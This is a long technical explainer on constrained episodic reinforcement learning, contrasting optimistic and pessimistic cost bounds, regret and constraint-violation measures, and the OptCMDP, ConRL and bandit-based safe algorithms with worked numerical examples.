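# Optimism about rewards and pessimism about costs in episodic reinforcement learning

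## The learning problem and the two directions of a confidence bound

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a cost and a limit on that cost. A self-driving car, for example, has to reach its destination quickly without crossing the middle of the road. The usual model for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman that most later papers cite.

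If the agent knows the task in advance, a CMDP is a solved planning problem. Otherwise, the agent learns what an action costs by taking it, usually many times, and some of those attempts may break the limit.

One family of algorithms handles this with confidence bounds. The agent uses its data so far to estimate every reward and cost, along with a range that very probably contains the true value, and it plans with one end of that range. For rewards it uses the high end, because an agent that overestimates actions it hasn't tried will try them. For costs it can use either end, and the choice determines whether it exceeds its cost limit while it learns.

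### The model

An episode is one run of the task and lasts a fixed number of steps $H$, called the horizon. There are $S$ states and $A$ actions. At step $h$, the agent in state $s$ takes action $a$, earns a reward with mean $r_h(s,a)$ and incurs a cost with mean $c_h(s,a)$. Both means lie between 0 and 1. The agent then moves to state $s'$ with probability $P_h(s'\mid s,a)$. The first state comes from a known distribution $\mu$.

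A policy $\pi$ is a rule for acting: for each step and state it gives the probability $\pi_h(a\mid s)$ of each action. Its value is the total it collects in an episode on average, $V_r(\pi)$ for reward and $V_c(\pi)$ for cost. With a budget $\tau$, the problem that Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, pose is

$$\max_{\pi}\; V_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c(\pi)\le\tau .$$

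The smallest CMDP has one state and one step. Suppose it has a cost budget of 0.4, a safe action with reward 0.2 and cost 0.1, and a risky action with reward 0.9 and cost 0.7. An agent that must always choose the same action can only take the safe one, for a value of 0.2. But if it takes the risky action with probability $p$, its expected cost is $0.1+0.6p$, which stays within budget up to $p=0.5$. The best policy therefore takes each action with probability 0.5, for a value of 0.55.

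This differs from ordinary Markov decision processes, where some deterministic policy is always optimal. Little randomisation is needed, though. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that $n$ constraints on long-run average cost require random choices in at most $n$ states. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) derives from Altman's theorems that, in a finite-horizon problem, a randomised policy that looks only at the current state can match the expected reward of any policy that uses the full history.

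One might still want to forbid randomized policies, because someone has to account for each decision afterwards. Doing so can lower the reward and also makes the problem harder to compute. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows that even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large instance.

### Why planning backwards fails, and what replaces it

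Backward induction is the textbook way to solve an ordinary Markov decision process. It finds the best action in every state at the last step, then uses the resulting values to find the best actions at the step before, and so on back to the start. The method rests on Bellman's principle, that the best continuation from a state does not depend on how the agent got there.

Bellman's principle can fail under a budget constraint. Moshe Haviv published a small counterexample in 1996, which Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) analyze in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*. A system may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states, on average. From the start, it has a one-half probability of entering a region where it spends 20% of its time in bad states, earns nothing and has no decisions to make. Otherwise it reaches a state $y$ with two actions. Action $a$ leads to 10 dollars per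 step, and action $b$ leads to 20 dollars per step with 10% of the time in bad states. An agent that started at $y$ would take $b$, since 10% is under the limit, but an agent that started at the beginning cannot, because its average would be half of 20% plus half of 10%, or 15%, which is over the limit.

Chong and colleagues explain that the other branch has already used part of the allowance, which leaves a limit of 5% at $y$, and $a$ is optimal for that tighter limit. So a version of Bellman's principle still holds, but the limit to use at $y$ depends on everything that might have happened elsewhere, and that information isn't available when backward induction reaches $y$. They concede that this is uncomfortable, since an agent at $y$ knows that it will never enter the bad region.

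For the same reason, the best policy depends on where episodes start. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a two-state example in which starting on the right earns credit towards the constraint and moving from left to right uses it up. If 60% of episodes start on the left, the best policy stays there one time in three. At 75% it stays two times in three, and at 100% it always stays. Tercan and Ozay (2025) point out in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that anyone who changes the starting distribution has to solve the problem again.

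Linear programming gets round all this by choosing every step's behaviour at once. The trick is a change of variable. The occupancy measure $q_h(s,a)$ of a policy is the probability that at step $h$ it is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. Expected reward is a complicated function of the action probabilities, which multiply along a trajectory, but it is just a weighted sum of occupancies, and so is expected cost. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, give the full programme with an objective cost to minimise. With a reward to maximise it reads

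$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{q\ge 0}\quad & \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\,r_h(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\,c_h(s,a)\le\tau,\\
& \sum_a q_1(s,a)=\mu(s)\quad\text{for every } s,\\
& \sum_a q_h(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}P_{h-1}(s\mid s',a')\,q_{h-1}(s',a')\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } h\ge 2 .
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line is the budget constraint. The third makes the occupancies agree with the starting distribution, and the last requires the probability of being in a state to equal the probability of having moved into it. There are $SAH$ unknowns. The agent recovers its policy from the solution as $\pi_h(a\mid s)=q_h(s,a)/\sum_b q_h(s,b)$.

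The programme also helps explain the coin toss. Without the budget constraint, the corners of the feasible region are deterministic policies, and a linear objective always has an optimum at a corner. The budget constraint creates new corners on the edges between deterministic policies, and these corners are mixtures of those policies. In the one-step example, the new corner gives each action an occupancy of 0.5.

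### Learning and the confidence radius

The agent knows the states, the actions, the horizon and the budget, but must learn $P$, $r$ and $c$. In each of $K$ episodes, it chooses a policy $\pi_k$ using data from earlier episodes, follows it throughout the episode, and records the states, actions, rewards and costs. Its estimates $\hat r$, $\hat c$ and $\hat P$ are sample averages of the recorded data.

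How far off can an average be? The confidence radius answers this at a stated probability. Liu and colleagues use a single radius for rewards, costs and transitions,

$$\beta_h^k(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{Z}{\max\{N_h^k(s,a),1\}}},\qquad Z=\log\frac{16\,S^2AHK}{\delta},$$

where $N_h^k(s,a)$ counts the earlier visits to that state and action at that step, and $\delta$ is the failure probability that the designer accepts. The radius shrinks as one over the square root of the visits, so halving it takes four times the data. The long product inside the logarithm is there because the agent needs every estimate, at every step and in every episode, to lie within its radius at the same time.

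Meeting that demand takes fewer visits than it might seem. With 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps, 10,000 episodes and $\delta=0.01$, the formula gives $Z\approx 25.1$, and a radius of 0.2 takes 628 visits. Cutting $\delta$ to 0.0001 raises the number to 743. An action with no visits has a radius of about 5, which is uninformative for a quantity between 0 and 1.

Algorithms usually adjust an estimate by adding or subtracting a multiple of the radius, called a bonus. For costs, Liu and colleagues multiply the radius by $1+HS$, because errors in the estimated transitions also cause errors in the predicted cost of an episode. This factor is 101 in the case above.

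### Regret and two ways to count violations

Regret is the total expected reward that the agent gives up over $K$ episodes by not playing the best policy $\pi^*$ that meets the constraint:

$$\text{regret}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(V_r(\pi^*)-V_r(\pi_k)\bigr).$$

Overspending needs its own account, and the literature keeps two, which differ in where a plus sign goes:

$$\text{hard violation}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[V_c(\pi_k)-\tau\bigr]_+,\qquad \text{signed violation}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(V_c(\pi_k)-\tau\bigr),$$

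with $[x]_+=\max\{x,0\}$. Hard violation counts an episode under budget as zero. Signed violation counts it as negative, so a cautious episode can pay for a reckless one. Many papers speak of strong and weak violation instead. The notation needs a careful look here, because Liu and colleagues also write a plus sign in the violation that their second algorithm bounds, but outside the sum, where it does nothing to stop cancellation.

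An agent can have zero signed violation and still exceed the budget in half of its episodes. Suppose that, in the one-step example, the agent alternates between the safe action in odd episodes and the risky one in even episodes. Its costs are 0.1 and 0.7, which are 0.3 below and 0.3 above the budget, so signed violation is zero after every pair. Its average reward is 0.55, the same as the best policy's, so regret is zero too. Yet over 1,000 episodes the hard violation comes to 150. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) describe this pattern in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, and remark that driving overcautiously in the next episode does not make up for crashing the vehicle into a wall. They add that the pattern is not just an artefact of loose proofs, because the standard primal-dual algorithms, which put a penalty on the constrained cost and adjust it as they learn, do swing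 from one side of the limit to the other.

Regret has a similar flaw, because an agent that ignores the budget can earn more than $\pi^*$ and make its regret negative. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that such policies can easily keep signed regret low. Efroni and colleagues therefore take the positive part of each episode's regret as well. When every $\pi_k$ is within budget, taking the positive part changes nothing, since no such policy can earn more than $\pi^*$ and each term is already at least zero.

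Theorists judge these totals by how they grow with $K$. A hard violation that grows like $\sqrt K$ is unbounded, but the average overrun per episode shrinks towards zero. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) claims to give an algorithm whose hard violation stays constant up to logarithmic factors.

### Optimism and pessimism

Optimism means planning as if unknown quantities were as favourable as the data allow, using the upper end of the confidence range for a reward and the lower end for a cost. Pessimism about a cost means planning with the upper end instead. If the true cost lies in the range, a plan that stays within budget under this estimate also stays within budget under the true cost.

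Suppose the agent in the earlier one-step example knows everything except the cost of the risky action. It estimates this cost as 0.7, which happens to be correct, with a confidence radius of 0.2. The agent plays the risky action as often as the budget seems to allow, given whichever cost it uses for planning.

| Cost assumed for the risky action | Probability of the risky action | True expected cost | True expected reward |
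|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (full knowledge) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 (lower bound, optimism) | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.725 |
| 0.9 (upper bound, pessimism) | 0.375 | 0.325 | 0.4625 |

The optimist exceeds the cost budget by 0.15 and earns more reward than the best policy within the budget. The pessimist stays below the budget but earns 0.0875 less reward than that policy. Both errors shrink with the confidence radius. At a radius of 0.05, which takes sixteen times the data, the optimist's true cost is 0.427 and the pessimist's reward is 0.523. The optimist reaches this radius sooner because it initially tries the risky action twice as often as the pessimist.

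The table makes the optimist look slightly too good because its estimate is exact. Suppose instead that lucky early samples give an estimate of 0.5, with the same radius. The upper bound is then 0.7, and the pessimist chooses the best policy. The lower bound is 0.3, so always playing the risky action appears to be within budget, and the optimist plays it in every episode at a true cost of 0.7. The pessimist's plan would go over budget only if the estimate were off by more than the radius.

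Before the agent has data, pessimism rules out every plan because the upper bounds on nearly all costs are too high. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) state in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can certify any policy as safe without prior knowledge. The usual remedy is a baseline policy whose expected cost $c_0$ is known in advance to be below the budget $\tau$. The difference $\tau-c_0$ is the safety margin. In the example, the safe action is the baseline, with $c_0=0.1$ and a margin of 0.3.

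Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, analyse an algorithm that turns this into a formula. It uses both ends of the range: it searches for a promising policy under optimistic costs, then computes a pessimistic cost $w$ for that policy. If $w$ is over budget, it plays the baseline with probability

$$\lambda=\frac{w-\tau}{w-c_0}$$

and the promising policy otherwise. With $w=0.9$ this gives $\lambda=0.625$, which leaves 0.375 for the risky action, as in the table. The formula also shows what the margin buys. If the safe action cost 0.35 instead of 0.1, the risky one would get only 9% of the episodes, and the agent would learn about it that much more slowly.

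While the confidence radius is positive, the pessimistic algorithm in the table cannot choose the best policy, because its cost estimate for $p=0.5$ is above the limit. Pessimistic algorithms have to compensate with a larger bonus on rewards, or they would explore too little.

Notation in this field can mislead readers about whether an estimate is an upper or a lower bound. Liu and colleagues define their pessimistic cost estimate as $\hat c + (1+HS)\beta$, an upper bound, but write it as $\underline{c}$, which most readers will take to mean a lower bound. Efroni and colleagues subtract the confidence radius from both the objective and the constraint costs. Because they minimise the objective, both subtractions are optimistic, equivalent to using a high reward and a low cost.

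Other papers, including those by Müller and colleagues and by Tercan and Ozay, require the expected total of a safety quantity $u$ to stay *above* a threshold, so pessimism means using a lower bound on $u$. If $u$ is between 0 and 1, an episodic problem of this kind can be rewritten in terms of costs by setting the cost of each step to $1-u$ and the budget to $H$ minus the threshold. A lower bound on $u$ then becomes an upper bound on the cost.

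### What "safe" means here

The guarantee that Liu and colleagues seek is

$$\Pr\bigl(V_c(\pi_k)\le\tau\ \text{for all } k=1,\dots,K\bigr)\ge 1-\delta .$$

The guarantee involves two kinds of chance, and $\delta$ covers one of them, the chance that the data are misleading. The guarantee may fail if any estimate falls outside its confidence radius, which happens with probability at most $\delta$ over the whole of learning. Zuo and Stradi likewise require every constraint to hold in every episode on one common high-probability event. A separate guarantee for each episode would be far weaker, since a 1% chance of failure per episode makes at least one failure in 1,000 independent episodes almost certain.

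The other kind of chance arises within an episode, and $V_c$ averages over it. A policy counts as safe if its *expected* cost is within budget. Vignola and colleagues use the same criterion for robots with continuous states and actions. The criterion does not directly limit the cost of a single episode. In the one-step example, the best policy is safe in this sense, yet half of its episodes cost 0.7 against a budget of 0.4. Over 1,000 episodes, its outcomes are hardly different from those of the alternating agent, which has a hard violation of 150. The only difference is that the alternating agent decides in advance to take the risky action in every second episode, while the best policy decides by coin flip each time.

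*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) raises the same objection with a simple task. Each move left brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, and a move right ends the episode. Under a limit of 5 on expected damage, an optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Its average damage is 5, but about a third of its episodes exceed that, and one in six reaches 10 or more. A policy that goes left exactly five times earns the same average reward with no variation, but the expected-cost limit does not distinguish between the two policies.

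*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists a stricter formulation, in which the total cost of an episode must stay under the limit with probability 1. If the costs in the one-step example are fixed amounts, this would rule out the risky action entirely and cut the best value from 0.55 to 0.2. Step-wise constraints, which limit the mean cost of each action, are another option.

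The expected total is often what matters for fuel or money, which add up over many episodes. It is also usable for accidents if the designer chooses the cost carefully. If a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, and everything else has a cost of 0, then the expected cost is the probability of a crash, and a budget of 0.001 permits an average of one crash per thousand episodes.

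## OptCMDP, which plans with lower bounds on costs

In March 2020 Efroni and colleagues published two algorithms that always plan with low estimates of costs. OptCMDP chooses a policy together with the most favourable model of the task that the data allow. OptCMDP-bonus needs less computation because it plans with one adjusted model. Both require that some policy meets the budget, but neither needs a baseline policy or a safety margin. Their paper also has two algorithms that turn the constraint into a weighted penalty. These need even less computation, but their bounds cover only signed violation.

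### The set of plausible models

Before each episode, OptCMDP puts a range around everything it has estimated. With one constraint, the radius for a mean reward or cost after $n$ visits is $\beta=\sqrt{L/n}$, where $L=2\ln(12\,SAHK/\delta)$. The radius for a transition probability is

$$\beta^P_h(s'\mid s,a)=2\sqrt{\frac{\hat P(1-\hat P)\,L'}{n}}+\frac{14\,L'}{3n},\qquad L'=\ln\frac{6\,SAHK}{\delta},$$

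with $\hat P$ short for $\hat P_h(s'\mid s,a)$. The factor $\hat P(1-\hat P)$ is there because events that nearly always or nearly never happen are easier to estimate. Take the case from the last section, with 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps, 10,000 episodes and $\delta=0.01$. After 2,500 visits, a transition estimated at 0.5 has a radius of 0.13, and one that has never occurred has a radius of 0.04.

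A model is plausible if all its rewards, costs and transition probabilities lie in their ranges. The agent looks for the policy and plausible model that together predict the most reward, among pairs that predict a cost of at most $\tau$.

Part of this search is trivial. Raising a reward to the top of its range or lowering a cost to the bottom never makes a pair worse, so the agent can fix $r^+=\hat r+\beta$ and $c^-=\hat c-\beta$ in advance. The agent still has to choose the transition probabilities, because they must sum to one and neither end of their range is always best. Whether it is good to reach a state depends on what the policy does there. If the chance of entering a costly state could be anything from 1% to 9%, the agent may well plan with 1%.

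### The extended linear program

The linear program of the last section took the dynamics as given. If they are unknown too, its flow constraint multiplies one unknown, $P$, by another, $q$, and the program is no longer linear. The way out is another change of variable. Let $z_h(s,a,s')$ be the probability that at step $h$ the agent is in state $s$, takes action $a$ and moves to $s'$, so that $z_h(s,a,s')=P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,q_h(s,a)$. With rewards maximised, the program that Efroni and colleagues solve is

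$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{z\ge 0}\quad & \sum_{h,s,a,s'} z_h(s,a,s')\,r^+_h(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{h,s,a,s'} z_h(s,a,s')\,c^-_h(s,a)\le\tau,\\
& \sum_{a,x} z_1(s,a,x)=\mu(s)\quad\text{for every } s,\\
& \sum_{x,b} z_{h-1}(x,b,s)=\sum_{a,x} z_h(s,a,x)\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } h\ge2,\\
& (\hat P-\beta^P)\sum_{y} z_h(s,a,y)\;\le\; z_h(s,a,s')\;\le\;(\hat P+\beta^P)\sum_{y} z_h(s,a,y)\quad\text{for every } h,s,a,s'.
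\end{aligned}
$$

The last line keeps the dynamics plausible. The sum over $y$ is just $q_h(s,a)$, so the line requires $z/q$, which is the transition probability, to stay within its range. Since $\hat P$ and $\beta^P$ are known numbers, every line is linear in $z$. The solution contains both things the agent was looking for:

$$\pi_h(a\mid s)=\frac{\sum_{s'}z_h(s,a,s')}{\sum_{b,s'}z_h(s,b,s')},\qquad \tilde P_h(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{z_h(s,a,s')}{\sum_y z_h(s,a,y)} .$$

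The program's drawback is its size. It has $S^2AH$ unknowns instead of $SAH$, and the agent has to solve it before every episode. If $AH = 50$, the program has 5,000 unknowns instead of 500 with 10 states, and 50 million instead of 50,000 with 1,000 states.

### The cheaper version

OptCMDP-bonus avoids the larger program by planning with the estimated dynamics $\hat P$ as they are. To stay optimistic, it enlarges the bonus on rewards and costs to

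$$b_h(s,a)=\beta_h(s,a)+H\sum_{s'}\beta^P_h(s'\mid s,a),$$

and plans with $\hat r+b$ and $\hat c-b$. The factor $H$ is there because an error about the next state can distort the prediction by at most the reward or cost of a whole remaining episode. The result is an ordinary CMDP, which the smaller program solves.

These bonuses can make a predicted total wrong by the order of $\sqrt S H^2$, even though the true total lies between 0 and $H$, and can push predicted costs far below zero. A barely explored action with a negative predicted cost then lets the plan include high-cost actions elsewhere and still satisfy the constraint. Algorithms for unconstrained learning usually truncate impossible values at each step of backward induction. Efroni and colleagues found no way to enforce this truncation in a linear program over occupancy measures and left open whether any efficient method exists.

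The regret bounds for OptCMDP and OptCMDP-bonus have the same $\sqrt K$ term but very different constant terms. The constant term is $(\sqrt N+H)H^2SA$ for OptCMDP and $S^2H^4A(NH+S)$ for OptCMDP-bonus, where $N$ is the largest number of states that can follow a given state and action. With 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and $N=10$, the constant terms are about 66,000 for OptCMDP and 550 million for OptCMDP-bonus. No policy can lose more than 10 units of reward per episode here, so the second bound guarantees nothing for the first 55 million episodes. These bounds are worst-case and omit logarithmic factors, and OptCMDP-bonus may do much better in practice.

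### Why the regret grows as the square root of K

The proof for OptCMDP follows the same pattern as the proofs for most optimistic algorithms. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every true reward, cost and transition probability lies in its range in every episode, and the rest of the proof assumes this.

Let $\tilde V_r(\pi_k)$ and $\tilde V_c(\pi_k)$ be the predicted reward and cost of the policy $\pi_k$, computed with $r^+$, $c^-$ and the chosen dynamics $\tilde P$. The true dynamics $P$ are plausible, so the agent can choose the best safe policy $\pi^*$ together with $P$. With this choice, the predicted cost of $\pi^*$ is at most its true cost, because $c^-\le c$, and its true cost is at most $\tau$. So $\pi^*$ is feasible in every episode's planning problem, however little data there is.

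This also means that the program always has a solution. *DOPE* (2021) presents an algorithm that uses upper bounds on costs instead. That algorithm's program may have no solution in the first episodes, when the radii are large, so the agent has to play a baseline policy until the program has one.

The predicted reward of $\pi^*$ under the true dynamics is at least its true reward, because $r^+\ge r$. The agent chose the pair with the highest predicted reward, so

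$$\tilde V_r(\pi_k)\;\ge\;V_r(\pi^*),\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad V_r(\pi^*)-V_r(\pi_k)\;\le\;\tilde V_r(\pi_k)-V_r(\pi_k).$$

The unknown policy $\pi^*$ has dropped out, leaving the gap between the predicted and true values of $\pi_k$, the policy the agent is about to run. If the prediction is far off, the agent will probably visit the places where the errors are and collect data there.

A standard identity, the value difference lemma, breaks this gap into errors at single steps:

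$$\tilde V_r(\pi_k)-V_r(\pi_k)=\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\bigl(r^+_h-r_h\bigr)(s_h,a_h)+\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s'}\bigl(\tilde P_h-P_h\bigr)(s'\mid s_h,a_h)\,\tilde V_{r,h+1}(s')\Bigr].$$

The average is over real episodes of $\pi_k$, and $\tilde V_{r,h+1}(s')$ is the reward that the plan predicts from state $s'$ onwards. Each reward error is at most $2\beta$. The errors in the dynamics are larger, because each is multiplied by a predicted later reward of up to about $H$. The radius for a next state with probability $P$ is roughly $\sqrt{P/n}$, and the sum of $\sqrt P$ over $N$ possible next states is at most $\sqrt N$, which it reaches when all are equally likely. So the error at one step is of the order of $H\sqrt{N/n}$, plus terms that shrink as $1/n$.

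Now the errors have to be added up over all episodes. Take a single state and action at a single step. Over $n$ visits, the sum of one over the root of the visit count is

$$1+1+\frac1{\sqrt2}+\frac1{\sqrt3}+\dots+\frac1{\sqrt{n-1}}\;\le\;1+2\sqrt n .$$

There are $SAH$ such counters, and together they record $HK$ visits. The sum of their square roots is largest when the visits are spread evenly, so the total over all of learning is at most

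$$SAH+2\sqrt{SAH\cdot HK}=SAH+2H\sqrt{SAK}.$$

In the running case, this sum is about 14,600 over 100,000 steps. Efroni and colleagues need the sum for expected rather than actual visits, which adds constants and logarithms. Multiplying the sum by the step error of $H\sqrt N$ gives regret of order $\sqrt{SANH^4K}$.

Since they count only the positive part of each episode's regret, they also claim that the prediction error is never negative. This can fail for OptCMDP, which may choose dynamics under which a policy's cost and reward are both lower than their true values. The bound still holds because their lemma bounds the absolute value of the errors.

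### The same argument for the budget

The excess cost of an episode splits into two parts:

$$V_c(\pi_k)-\tau=\bigl(V_c(\pi_k)-\tilde V_c(\pi_k)\bigr)+\bigl(\tilde V_c(\pi_k)-\tau\bigr).$$

The second part is at most zero because every plan's predicted cost is within budget. The overrun is therefore at most the error in the predicted cost, and these errors add up in the same way as the errors in reward. Since the argument applies to each episode separately, the bound holds for hard violation, where episodes under budget do not offset episodes over it.

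A sharper proof could not bring the bound on constraint violation down to zero, as the one-step example from the last section shows. Suppose again that the agent knows everything except the cost of the risky action, which is 0.7. It chooses that action with probability $p$, set so that the predicted cost equals the budget of 0.4. The true cost is higher by $p(0.7-c^-)$, where $c^-$ is the lower bound on the risky action's cost. As long as the estimate is within its confidence radius of the true cost, $c^-$ is at most 0.7, so no episode costs less than the budget and nearly all cost more.

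If the estimate is exact throughout, the overrun is $p\beta$ in every episode where $p$ is below one. Since $p$ is also the expected number of visits to the risky action, the total violation in those episodes is the sum of the radii over those visits. This is the visit-count sum, which grows as $\sqrt K$.

With the radius above and $\delta=0.01$, the hard violation is about 820 after 10,000 episodes and about 1,710 after 40,000, so the average overrun per episode falls from 0.08 to 0.04. An agent that always took the risky action would have a hard violation of 3,000 after 10,000 episodes.

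### What the published bound should say

Efroni and colleagues give the leading term, for regret and hard violation alike, as

$$\tilde O\bigl(\sqrt{S\,N\,H^4K}\bigr),$$

where the tilde hides logarithms. It lacks the factor $A$ that the argument above produces. Their description of $N$ is also ambiguous, as the maximum number of non-zero transition probabilities "across the entire state-action pairs". Liu and colleagues take this to be a count over all pairs at once, bound it by $S^2A$, and so list OptCMDP's regret as $H^2\sqrt{S^3AK}$.

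The proof settles the matter. It uses $N$ only when it adds up errors over the states that can follow one state and one action, and at one point it says outright that such a distribution has at most $N$ non-zero terms. So $N\le S$. The lemma on visit counts contributes $\sqrt{SAH^2K}$, and multiplying by $H\sqrt N$ gives $\sqrt{SANH^4K}$. The $A$ went missing when the authors combined the two. The bound in terms of states and actions is therefore

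$$\tilde O\bigl(H^2\sqrt{S^2AK}\bigr).$$

The upper bound in Liu and colleagues' table is valid but too large by a factor of $\sqrt S$. It contains $A$ only because they interpret $N$ as a quantity that includes $A$.

The leading term should include the $A$. With one state and one step, the printed term would be $\sqrt K$ for any number of actions, which would wrongly imply that finding the best of a thousand actions is no harder than finding the better of two.

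Even the corrected bound is loose for small problems. Regret can't exceed $HK$, and $H^2\sqrt{S^2AK}$ only drops below that when $K$ exceeds $S^2AH^2$. In the running case, that takes more than 50,000 episodes, even without constants or logarithmic factors.

### A total budget over all episodes

*Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings* (Brantley, Dudík and colleagues, 2020) presents nearly the same method, developed independently. Like OptCMDP-bonus, its algorithm, ConRL, adds a bonus to rewards, subtracts it from costs and plans with the estimated dynamics. ConRL's bonus is smaller than OptCMDP-bonus's because it only has to cover errors in the value of $\pi^*$. This keeps $\pi^*$ feasible and its reward overestimated, which is all the proof above requires.

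Their bound on regret and violation, converted from an average to a total, is of order $H^{2.5}S\sqrt{AK}$. This is larger than OptCMDP's bound by a factor of $\sqrt H$, even though their setting is easier because the dynamics are the same at every step, so visits at different steps can be pooled. The conference version had a smaller power of $H$, which they corrected after a reader found a mistake in the proof.

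Both bounds contain a factor of $S$, whereas the bounds for the best unconstrained algorithms contain only $\sqrt S$. Brantley and colleagues attribute this to the failure of Bellman's principle. The sharper unconstrained proof relies on the optimal policy being optimal from every state, but in a CMDP it is optimal only from the initial state.

The OptCMDP analysis defines violation as a signed average, but its proof first bounds each episode's overrun by a sum of absolute errors, so the argument should also apply to hard violation.

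The paper's main additions are two other kinds of constraint. The first applies a convex function $g$ to the expected totals of several quantities and requires the result to be at most zero. One use is imitation, where the agent has to keep its behaviour close to an expert's. Doing something too rarely is then also a deviation, so lower totals are not always better, and the planner may pick any value in each confidence range. The planning problem becomes convex instead of linear. If $g$ changes by at most $L_g$ per unit of change in its inputs, the violation bound grows by a factor of $L_g$ times the number of quantities. However, the guarantee applies $g$ to the *average* over episodes, so an agent that does something too often in some episodes and too rarely in others may have no violation if the deviations cancel.

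The other kind is a knapsack constraint, a total budget $B$ for all $K$ episodes together, which the agent must not exceed. Here there is a neat way to absorb the $\sqrt K$ overrun: set the money aside beforehand. If $G$ is the bound on the total overrun, the planner uses a budget of

$$(1-\varepsilon)\frac BK\ \text{ per episode, with }\ \varepsilon=\frac GB .$$

Suppose there are 10,000 episodes, a total budget of 4,000 and a possible overrun of 1,000. Then $\varepsilon=0.25$, and the planner allows 0.3 per episode instead of 0.4. Planned spending is at most 3,000 and the overrun at most 1,000, so the total stays within 4,000. To ensure that a plan exists under the reduced budget, Brantley and colleagues assume a null action, which ends the episode with no reward and no cost. Playing $\pi^*$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and the null action otherwise is then always feasible in the planning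 problem.

Keeping a reserve reduces the reward. The bound on the average regret per episode is $2HG/B$, which in this example is 0.5 and hardly informative. With a hundred times as many episodes, $B$ grows a hundredfold and $G$ only tenfold, so the bound drops to 0.05. The method needs $B$ to be large compared with $\sqrt K$, whereas Cheung's earlier algorithm, for a single long episode, needed a budget on the order of $K^{2/3}$.

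Brantley and colleagues tested ConRL on two small grid worlds. In one, a rover has to avoid rocks, and in the other, the agent should not push a box into corners. ConRL solved both in far fewer episodes than two earlier methods and consumed substantially less of the constrained quantity in total. Those methods weren't built to explore efficiently, so the comparison mostly shows that fast learning keeps total consumption down, even when the agent underestimates costs. The experiments used a faster heuristic instead of the exact linear program.

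### When such a violation is acceptable

A violation that grows as $\sqrt K$ is easy to accept for money, fuel or wear on a machine, because only the total matters and the average overrun per episode goes to zero. If the total has a strict limit, the reserve keeps the total within it. Brantley and colleagues give the examples of an advertiser who exhausts a monthly budget and a student annoyed by an online test. A violation in a simulator is also harmless, provided learning stops before the policy is used.

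Violations are much harder to accept when the cost is an injury. Brantley and colleagues name drug recommendations for severe diseases and self-driving cars as cases that need careful review, and Liu and colleagues add power systems. If total violation grows as $\sqrt K$, half of it occurs in the first quarter of the episodes, so in a medical setting the earliest patients would bear the most risk. A guarantee that average violation vanishes in the long run also doesn't help a system that will run for only a few hundred episodes.

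For such cases, Brantley and colleagues suggest giving the algorithm data collected in advance, even if collecting it is costly. They say that any exploration without such data will "inevitably violate constraints *sometimes*". This is true of an agent that starts with no knowledge, but an agent can use a baseline policy instead of the data, as Liu and colleagues do.

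## OptPess-LP, which plans with upper bounds on costs

An agent that plans with upper bounds on costs can stay within budget in every episode, provided it starts with a safe policy to fall back on. The proof is short. It is harder to prove that the agent also learns to collect as much reward as the budget allows, because the upper bounds usually make the best policy appear to exceed the budget. OptPess-LP, the main algorithm of Liu and colleagues, addresses this by inflating unknown rewards far more than ordinary optimism would, an idea that comes from work on bandits.

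### Origins in one-step problems

In a bandit problem, the agent picks an action, sees its reward and starts again. This is a CMDP with one state, where each round is a one-step episode. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) studies the case where every action is a vector and its mean loss is a linear function with unknown coefficients. A second linear function, built from the same coefficients, must stay under a limit in every round. One motivating example is a power grid, whose operator must stay within the grid's limits while learning how customers respond.

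Their algorithm, Safe-LUCB, first chooses at random among actions small enough to stay within the limit for any coefficients within the assumed bounds. It then considers only actions that are safe under every plausible set of coefficients, and picks the one with the lowest plausible loss. Because the best action may not be among those the agent can certify as safe, Amani and colleagues use a long random phase, which makes the regret grow as $K^{2/3}$. The regret grows as $\sqrt K$ only if the best action stays below the limit by an amount that the agent knows.

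Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, reach $\sqrt K$ without that knowledge, by changing two things. They constrain the expected cost of the policy instead of the cost of each action, so the agent can mix a doubtful action with a safe one. They also give rewards a larger bonus than costs. For a bandit with $A$ separate actions, their algorithm OPB solves this program before each round:

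$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_a \pi(a)\bigl(\hat r(a)+\alpha_r\beta(a)\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a \pi(a)\bigl(\hat c(a)+\alpha_c\beta(a)\bigr)\le\tau,$$

with $\alpha_c=1$ and $\alpha_r=1+2/(\tau-c_0)$, where $c_0$ is the known cost of a safe action. Some solution always uses at most two actions, so the agent can simply compare all pairs instead of running a solver.

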